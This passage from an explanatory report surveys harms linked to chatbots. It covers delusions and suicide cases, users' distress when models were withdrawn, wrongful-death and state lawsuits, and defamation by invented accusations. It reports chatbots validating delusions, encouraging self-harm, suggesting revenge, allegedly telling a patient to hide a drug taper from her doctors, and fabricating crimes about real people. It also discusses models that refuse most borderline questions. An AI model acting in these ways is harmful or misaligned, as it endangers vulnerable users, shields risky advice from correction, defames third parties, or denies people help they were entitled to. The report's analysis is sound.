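For other patients, recovery may be temporary. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who had slept very little when she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Doctors admitted her to hospital within hours. She went home after a week with no delusions, but three months later she was again convinced that she was in contact with her brother.

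By then Ms. A had stopped her antipsychotic drug, restarted a prescription stimulant and lost more sleep. ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and Pierre and colleagues write that her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. She recovered again after three days in hospital. Her case shows why it is too early to call a harm reversed when a patient is discharged, and why it is hard to blame the chatbot for everything that happens afterward.

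A user can die before anyone outside the conversation knows there is a problem. One of the 19 users studied by Moore and colleagues died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, so any intervention would have had to come during the conversation. The 19 users' logs contained 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Within its next few replies, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. These cases show that chatbots have given dangerous replies to people in crisis, but 69 messages from a few badly affected users are not enough to estimate a failure rate for chatbots in general. Some families have sued over other deaths.

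OpenAI has since trained its models to respond better. On a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, it rated 91% of an updated GPT-5's answers as acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians who helped judge the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the right answer is not always clear.

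### Distress may come first

Nearly all the evidence on heavy use is affected by the problem of reverse causation, since loneliness may lead people to talk to chatbots. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but this cannot account for someone whose marriage broke down in the second week and who then chatted for longer because she was lonely. Her case would still strengthen the correlation between long conversations and loneliness at the end.

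Some chatbot users will develop psychosis by coincidence. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop a first psychotic illness each year whether or not they use chatbots, then 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would develop one each year. Many of them would have alarming conversations in their chat histories even if those conversations hadn't contributed to their illness, and journalists could easily find such cases.

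The Vanderbilt researchers found that 61% of the patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without any sign of having used it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If so, they turn to the chatbot because they are already ill. But the chatbot could still make the illness worse, and Sheffield thinks it can. Showing that distress came first would therefore not rule out harm from the chatbot, just as alcohol can harm a drinker who was depressed before he started drinking.

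A trial could test how chatbot use affects loneliness by asking a random selection of heavy users to cut down. Nobody could ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to an agreeable chatbot, so researchers will have to rely on whether chatbot use or symptoms came first. Teams at the University of California, San Francisco and at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

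### People who say a chatbot helped

The same doubts apply to evidence of benefit. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Of these, 3%, or about 30 students, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them are right, the benefit was as irreversible as the harm in the worst cases. But they may have recovered anyway, and the survey could not include users who had died by suicide.

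Better evidence comes from a randomised trial, cited by Moore and colleagues, of a chatbot designed for therapy. Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with it than people on a waiting list did. Some of the improvement may have come from the attention, and the result does not apply to general chatbots not designed for treatment. Østergaard told Aarhus University that the trials so far had not impressed him. Yet his team found 32 patients in the Danish records who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company, about as many as seemed to have been harmed.

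These benefits are a reason for caution about having chatbots end every conversation about suicide. Moore and colleagues note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients if the other party handles it well. Someone with nobody else to talk to may be worse off after a refusal, and a count of harmful messages would not include that case.

### When a company takes the chatbot away

Removing a system can also hurt its users. In February 2023, the company behind Replika stopped the chatbot from engaging in erotic role-play, and users who had thought of it as a partner described the change as a bereavement.

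Something similar happened on a larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments from users in Japanese and English. One Japanese user compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and reported crying all morning. The backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and users protested again when the company announced that it would withdraw the model in February 2026.

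*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users objected that OpenAI had, without warning, removed a tool they had built their work around. People who post in a campaign are probably more upset than those who noticed the change and carried on.

Losing a chatbot may be dangerous for a person who is already deluded. Many of the users studied by Moore and colleagues feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot. One believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge.

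A company can restore access to an old model, as OpenAI did, for as long as it keeps a copy and is willing to offer it. Users' grief may be harder to undo. Studies of GPT-4o's withdrawal rely on posts and comments written around the time, and they do not show how many of the users who were upset then were still upset a month later.

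## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries after chatbot conversations

Since October 2024, families and users have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over suicides, killings and medical injuries. Each side in an American civil case can demand documents from the other before trial, so a lawsuit can bring together a user's conversations and the company's own records of them, which researchers rarely see together.

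### What a court file can establish

A chat transcript records what the user read and when, so it can show how long after reading a text the user came to harm. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never had that information. A company's records can also show whether its software detected a problem and whether anyone responded, which outsiders can rarely find out.

Most of the public evidence so far comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint gives one side's account, and that side's lawyers choose which messages to quote. If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case early, the judge must assume the alleged facts are true and decide only whether the law could offer a remedy, so a family can win at this stage without proving anything about what happened. None of the cases described below has gone to a verdict.

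Lawsuits are also weak evidence of how often chatbots contribute to deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a court motion covering eight suits against OpenAI, five of them over deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In these cases a family found the conversations and a lawyer agreed to sue, whereas nobody sues when a chatbot talks someone out of suicide. Transcripts also can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot, which is much of what the two sides dispute in these cases.

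### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded the Character.AI app in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to it within a couple of months, mostly through conversations with a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Her account appears in a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

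On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he could come home to her right now. It urged him to. He harmed himself moments later and died within about an hour. (The ruling gives the year of his death as 2025, evidently a misprint.)

He had talked with the chatbot for ten months, but the act followed the last message almost immediately. A filter for talk of suicide might have missed that exchange, because "coming home" is harmless in most conversations. There were better opportunities to intervene earlier. His parents and therapist noticed the decline and tried to help, but none of them connected it with the chatbot. Garcia says the company could have checked users' ages and given people a way to report problems, and that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the danger.

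Character Technologies, the company behind the app, argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the entire suit because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that a company may defend its customers' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller do by challenging a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

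Conway reasoned that speech has to express something. The company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anyone's message. She relied on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about platforms that remove users' posts. Barrett had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice if the platform uses a language model to decide which posts are hateful.

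Critics thought the ruling was plainly wrong. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argued that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the judge could at most have asked who the speaker was. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was mistaken. But Goldman was uneasy about celebrating a listener's right to receive messages when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and used them to harm himself. He read the judge's phrase "at this stage" as an invitation to argue the point again once there was more evidence.

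That never happened. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Garcia had settled with the company, its two founders and Google, as shown by a court filing of 7 January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders, but maintained that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement left the speech question undecided, and one trial judge's provisional view does not bind other courts.

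### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of their complaint, he had started using ChatGPT in September 2024, partly as a study aid. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that his parents allege the chatbot was discussing methods of suicide with him by January and helping him plan his death by April.

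If those dates are right, there were about three months in which someone who saw the conversations could have stepped in. The complaint also describes earlier suicide attempts, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (Duffy, 2025) reports that he allegedly told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him.

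The parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. If so, the time to notice the problem, D, was close to zero for the software, but the flags could help only if they alerted a person or ended the conversation. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times. That number is harder to interpret, because a message that recommends a crisis line may mention suicide too.

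OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Raine's death was "not caused by ChatGPT". The company claims that Raine told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

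Both sides' figures could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between. If OpenAI's count is right, many appropriate messages reached him and did not prevent his death, which is discouraging for the hope that good replies can correct harmful ones. The company had acknowledged in August that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations.

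The full transcripts may settle some of this. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company says it gave the court the transcripts under seal, meaning the public could not read them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with others against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them all. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while other reports count 12. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. The litigation is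 still at an early stage.

Some plaintiffs are survivors. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced suits for two more people who it says developed psychosis after months of chatbot conversations. It says they are recovering but have scars that may never heal. A court could award them money for a lasting injury without deciding whether the injury is irreversible.

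### Victims who never read the text

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two lawsuits blame ChatGPT. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one alleges that the chatbot confirmed Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him, and the other alleges that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose".

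The bank that is executor of Adams's estate sued in state court, and a judge has grouped its case with Raine's. Soelberg's estate is a plaintiff in the other suit, which is in federal court. OpenAI tried to stop the federal suit and failed, so both can continue.

The usual argument for trusting text assumes that the reader can check it. Adams could not check what ChatGPT told her son, and if the allegations are true, he, the reader, was the danger to her. His delusion presumably developed over more than one conversation, which would have left some time to intervene. But only the user and the company can see the messages in a private chat. Adams would have had to learn of them from her son, who allegedly thought she was his enemy.

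In another case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University in which he killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. The court may therefore have to address the question that the Garcia settlement left open.

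One court has intervened before anyone died. In April 2026 a woman told a California judge that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. He had recently left a mental health facility, and she feared he would use ChatGPT to plan further threats. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and the judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was possible because the woman knew she was a target. It covered only that account, so he could presumably have used another chatbot.

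### Advice to patients

On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle software engineer with epilepsy who had died in February, sued OpenAI in California. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her seizure medicine and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. They also say it advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

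A taper lowers the dose in steps, which leaves time for someone to object. A doctor who heard about the plan could have stopped it at any step or supervised a safer taper. If the chatbot did tell Wan to keep the plan secret, its advice also delayed discovery by the people most likely to catch the error. She would then have had to ignore the instruction about secrecy before anyone could correct the rest of the advice, whereas the methotrexate patient in the earlier example only had to show someone her tablets.

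EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that no court has tested the claim that tapering off the drug contributed to her death. People with epilepsy can die suddenly even while taking their medicine, so her parents will need medical evidence as well as the transcript. The first news reports appeared before OpenAI's formal answer was due. TechSpot reports that in the Raine case, OpenAI has cited a term of use under which users agree not to rely on the output "as a sole source of truth". OpenAI may well cite the same term here.

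Earlier in 2026, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that its reassurance led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. On his account, earlier treatment could have prevented the embolism.

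### Whether the user's decision breaks the chain

In all these cases, a person acted between the text and the harm. To win damages, a family generally has to prove that the death would not have happened without the company's wrongdoing (factual cause) and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to hold the company responsible (proximate cause).

Factual cause is a question about probability. Suppose that similar people die at a rate r₀ without the chatbot and at a higher rate r₁ with it. The share of deaths among users that the chatbot accounts for is then

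(r₁ − r₀)/r₁,

which exceeds one half only if r₁ is more than twice r₀. Suppose the chatbot raises the risk from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. It would account for one death in three, but no family could show from the rates alone that it had more likely than not caused their own loss. Nobody knows either rate, so courts have to rely on evidence about the individual.

OpenAI stresses evidence that Raine's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. Mathias Habib's family makes the opposite claim about their son, who died at 15 after three months of chatbot conversations. Tech Justice Law says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. OpenAI says it has safeguards for sensitive conversations, especially with teenagers. If the family's account is accurate, it rules out one other explanation for his death, but people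 with no known history of mental health problems also die by suicide.

The user's own decision matters most in disputes over proximate cause. OpenAI says Raine misused ChatGPT, because its terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide, and that this misuse "directly and proximately" caused or contributed to the harm. A lawyer for the family told PolitiFact that the company's attempt to shift liability was disingenuous.

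Under Florida's traditional rule, as Conway explained, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless it had a legal duty to prevent it. A hospital takes on that duty when it confines a patient, because it can watch and restrain him. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had custody of her son, but Conway found another basis for a duty. Someone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. She held that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test, because the company had released the app to the public, allegedly knowing its dangers.

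By that logic, a user's suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation. A company cannot avoid responsibility because of a suicide if that is the very harm it should have guarded against. OpenAI's defence that the use was unforeseeable also looks weak if it had written a rule against such use and built software to detect it. Its argument is stronger when it says it could not have predicted one particular person's act, as in the Florida State case. A company can know that some of its several hundred million users will be suicidal or violent without knowing which ones. In the Raine case, the strength of that argument may depend on what the alleged 200 flags recorded and who saw them.

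In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, so safety training and referrals to helplines count in its favour. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) pleads both theories, for the design of ChatGPT and for a failure to warn about it.

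Strict liability applies only to products, though, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas or words as products. They rejected strict liability claims over a violent video game and over *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court let a man sue over a Lyft app that had allegedly distracted the driver who hit him. Conway drew a similar distinction, letting Garcia sue over defects in the app, such as missing age checks and chatbots with human mannerisms, but not over ideas expressed within it.

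Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He is at least partly right about text-only systems, since a chatbot's human mannerisms exist only in the words it writes. But a court can decide whether an app should check ages, or alert a person after repeated signs of danger, without judging any particular sentence. Those measures would also have given someone a chance to intervene.

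Failure-to-warn claims raise a separate problem of causation. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who did not read a product's warnings, or who already knew of the danger, cannot blame the injury on a failure to warn. Conway accepted, for now, Garcia's statement that she would have acted on a warning. Goldman asks whether she would have seen it, since her son was using the app.

### Suits by nine states

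Lawsuits by state governments may avoid some of these difficulties. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits were coordinated and share long identical passages, so they are hardly eight independent assessments of the evidence.

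The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe, particularly to parents, when they were harmful. Their examples include chatbots that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. In November 2025, before these suits, OpenAI said that it had safeguards to help people, especially teenagers, and was still training ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide users towards real-world support.

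A state that sues over misleading safety claims usually doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. It has to show that what the company told the public was deceptive, and internal documents are good evidence of that. Such a case could change how OpenAI designs and advertises ChatGPT even if no jury decides what caused any user's death. The eight suits and Florida's are now before courts in nine states, which may rule differently. Iowa has added a claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents, so its courts will consider harm from a chatbot's words and harm from an agent's actions in the same case.

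## Defamation cases and the limits of retraction

A chatbot can also harm people who never use it, by telling someone else something false about them. Defamation is a false statement to other people that damages a person's reputation. Since a reputation consists of what others believe, a correction can repair it only if it reaches the people who read the false claim and they go back to treating the person as they did before.

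### How a model invents a crime

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) explains that a chatbot predicts text instead of looking up documents the way a search engine does. A summary of a lawsuit usually contains a plaintiff, a defendant and an accusation. A model can supply all of these without having seen the lawsuit, and it tends to pick names that fit the setting.

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents. Riehl tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT then produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The complaint made no such accusation. Walters was a spokesman for the foundation, which may be why his name came up.

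Other falsehoods start from accurate reports. Jeffery Battle, an American businessman, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its search engine, Bing, combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed a bribery scandal, but ChatGPT described him as one of the people who went to prison for it. Accurate articles about the scandal would have put his name near words like "bribery" and "jail", and the model apparently mixed up who did what.

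A system can also merge reports about different organisations. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) describes how Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, confused two Munich publishers with companies that really were dubious.

Developers can test a model for defamatory output before they release it. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests on two models that Swiss universities released in October. Testers asked about a lawsuit that had never happened, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The models almost always denied that the lawsuit existed, except in Serbian, which the team chose because there is relatively little Serbian text to train on. When testers asked about private individuals, the models mostly refused to answer. The remaining answers either carried disclaimers or did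 not match a real person closely enough to identify them.

This is encouraging, but the team tested by hand and published no counts, and results in one language don't show how models behave in low-resource languages generally. The models may also have done well partly because they often refuse to answer. On a set of borderline questions, only some of which deserve a refusal, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the later stages of training. The Serbian result also matters for discovery, because someone who checks what a model writes about him in English may find nothing wrong while his neighbours read something different in their own language.

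### Many readers and no fixed text

A newspaper can correct a false accusation in its next issue, which much the same people will read. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each reader, so its developer has no single text to withdraw, and the person it defames cannot find out who has read which answer.

A repair is also hard to verify. Suppose a false claim appears in 2% of a model's answers about a woman, and each answer is independent. An engineer who asks about her ten times has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing the claim. He would have to ask 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 10,000 people ask about her, about 200 will read it.

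A company can instead filter the person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood's. The filter blocks the false story, but also everything true about Hood and anyone else with his name. It doesn't change the model, so the story could return if the company removed the filter or a user asked about the mayor without naming him.

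The victim cannot always ask a website to take the claim down. In the Munich case, Google's summary drew some connections that were not in the pages it cited, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Those claims existed only in the summary, so the defamed publishers could complain only to Google.

### A reader who did not believe it

Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT produced a false story that he had embezzled money from the Second Amendment Foundation. Frederick Riehl, the only reader in the case, sat on the foundation's board and already knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things. He established within 90 minutes that the story was false.

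In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out her reasoning. She held that the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact without checking. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and a message from ChatGPT that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began, and he had not believed the answer himself.

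Cason also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every false answer, however much care it took. As a public figure on this subject, Walters would also have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters offered nothing to rebut him.

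Finally, Walters admitted that he suffered no actual damage. The harm was about as reversible as harm from a false statement can be, because the reader corrected himself before anything else happened. Goldman thought the suit was too weak to offer much guidance for stronger ones. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026 (*AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？*, 2026).

### Customers who cancelled

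Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost business because people believed Google's claims about it. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers told the company that Google searches had led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The company says no government has ever sued it.

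The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the plaintiff's account of a customer who contacted the company in March 2025 because of what Google said. The chief executive told the customer that the claims were false, but the customer still cancelled a $150,000 contract. If this account is accurate, the correction reached the customer before the cancellation but did not prevent it. The customer may have had other reasons to cancel, and a denial from a company that stands to lose a sale is not the most convincing correction.

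Wolf River found out through these same cancellations. By then, it was too late to correct the claim for customers who had already signed with another installer. The cancellations would not include people who looked the company up and never called.

In a March 2025 letter to Google, Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June it estimated total damages of $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested these figures. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late. 報新聞 had found no ruling on the merits by mid-November. The Volokh Conspiracy's post describes this as a much stronger case than earlier ones, because the company is apparently not a public figure and seems to have evidence of real financial loss.

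### False claims that came back

Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction. Other plaintiffs say that they complained first and that the falsehoods continued.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias and invented answers. In October he sued Google. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware ruling that let this suit proceed, sets out his account. He first asked Google for a retraction in December 2023, in a public post about its chatbot Bard. A Google employee corresponded with him for about two months, then wrote that she had not managed to help and had resigned. His letters reached Google's legal department in July and August 2025.

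The suit concerns 22 answers dated after those letters. According to one, at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct. Others included a conviction for assault in 2001, an ex-wife who does not exist and a guilty plea for shooting a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of this is true. The variety makes retraction even harder, because correcting the claim about the shooting would not prevent new false claims.

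It is unclear how many people read these answers, and Starbuck may have been the only reader of some of the 22. He puts the number of readers at 2,843,917, but that figure came from Google's own chatbot, which he says routinely produces false statements about him. Judge Meghan Adams refused to discard the figure at this stage because Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible. Apart from his children and colleagues, Starbuck describes two people who raised such allegations with him, and his lawyer conceded that identifying them might be difficult.

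Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams found that the two cases differed. The Georgia judge had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas this case had barely started. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck says he had told Google about the problem in advance, which could help him prove actual malice. A complaint can therefore help the victim in court even if the model's answers don't improve. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Adams left the newer questions about AI for later in the case.

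James Keene has a similar complaint. He worked with the FBI, and the television series *Black Bird* tells how he befriended a suspected serial killer in prison. In May 2025, Google's summaries allegedly said that Keene was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, possibly because the system mixed up the two men. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that he complained within days and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error". In June 2026, a summary allegedly still said he was serving a life sentence. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September, and Keene added the newer statements to it in October.

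These American accounts are allegations, but the Munich court had a documented sequence of events. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for one of the publishers together with the German word for a fraud scheme, and Google's summary described the publisher as known for disreputable practices. The publishers' lawyers sent a formal warning on 2 February. Google replied from its complaints address that it could not process the message and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar summary, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The court thought Google had had its chance to act, although only eight days separated the warning from the second search.

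### Disclaimers as a defence

AI companies warn users that answers may be wrong, and they argue that a reader who has seen the warning will not take an answer as fact. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI went further in that case and suggested that its outputs can never really count as statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". This argument is too broad, because a sentence that accuses a man of embezzlement means the same thing to its reader however the system chose the words.

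The simpler argument about warnings succeeded in Georgia, but Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. According to Mealey's (2026), Google argued in the Keene case that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews either, because of the disclaimers. The judge treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. Adams likewise declined to rule on warnings whose wording and placement she had not seen.

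The Munich court rejected the defence. Google's summary carried an AI label and linked to its sources, but the judges held that it read as a complete answer and gave no sign of being unreliable. German law already protects people against false headlines, even if the article underneath corrects them, because many people read only the headline. The judges applied the same reasoning to people who read the summary and do not follow the links.

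Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind will fail. Experiments give little support for relying on disclaimers that heavily. As described earlier, AI labels barely reduced how persuasive a message was, and the most successful warning about a chatbot only halved its persuasive effect.

Even a warning that works may not protect the person whom the text accuses, because a reader does not have to believe an accusation to act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a homeowner thinks one solar company's offer is worth $500 more to her than a rival's, and that she would lose $10,000 if the first company turned out to be a fraud. If p is her estimate of the chance that it is one, she will choose the rival whenever

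10,000p > 500,

which means whenever p is above 5%. A disclaimer that cut her estimate from 60% to 20% would be a great success as a warning, and the company would still lose the sale. She could investigate, but she has little reason to spend an evening on it when another installer is available. With a wrong dose, the reader at least has her own safety at stake when she decides whether to check.

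### Retraction, money and injunctions

Many American states have retraction statutes, which encourage publishers to correct errors by limiting the damages a plaintiff can win if he never asked for a correction or if the publisher made one promptly. Under Georgia's statute, Walters could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked for a correction.

These statutes assume that the publisher can reach roughly the same audience twice. An AI company might do something similar by searching its records for the false claim and writing to the account holders who received it. But that would mean searching private conversations, and the notice would repeat the accusation to people who had skimmed past or forgotten it. The notice also would not reach anyone who used the service without an account.

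When a retraction fails or comes too late, courts award money. If a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract with Wolf River because of Google, paying the company its lost profit would make up for that part of its loss. Money can compensate for the damage to the company's standing among homeowners who now vaguely associate its name with a lawsuit, but not restore it. Starbuck's harm is even harder to repair with money, since he says he fears that someone will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit. Adams held that such distress was enough damage for the suit to continue, even under the stricter state law that Google wanted her to apply.

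A court could also order the company to stop. American judges have traditionally been reluctant to do this because the First Amendment makes them wary of banning speech in advance. They prefer to award damages afterwards. Some now allow a narrow order against repeating a statement once a court has found it defamatory. By then, a chatbot may have repeated the claim to thousands of people during years of litigation.

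German courts act sooner. In May 2026, about four months after the first search, the Munich court ordered Google not to repeat specific claims about the publishers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement because only Google controls the system that writes it. They refused to apply to it the lenient rules for ordinary search results, which German law treats as essential for using the internet.

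The ruling is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal. Earlier, in September 2025, a Frankfurt court had rejected surgeons' complaint about a medical summary because the text was not false when read as a whole, but it accepted that Google could in principle be liable. Neither kind of ruling corrects a summary for people who have already read it, and an order that lists forbidden claims may not cover a new falsehood about the same company.

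### A right to accurate data

European privacy law offers a different remedy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. They do not have to prove that anybody believed the error or that it cost them money.

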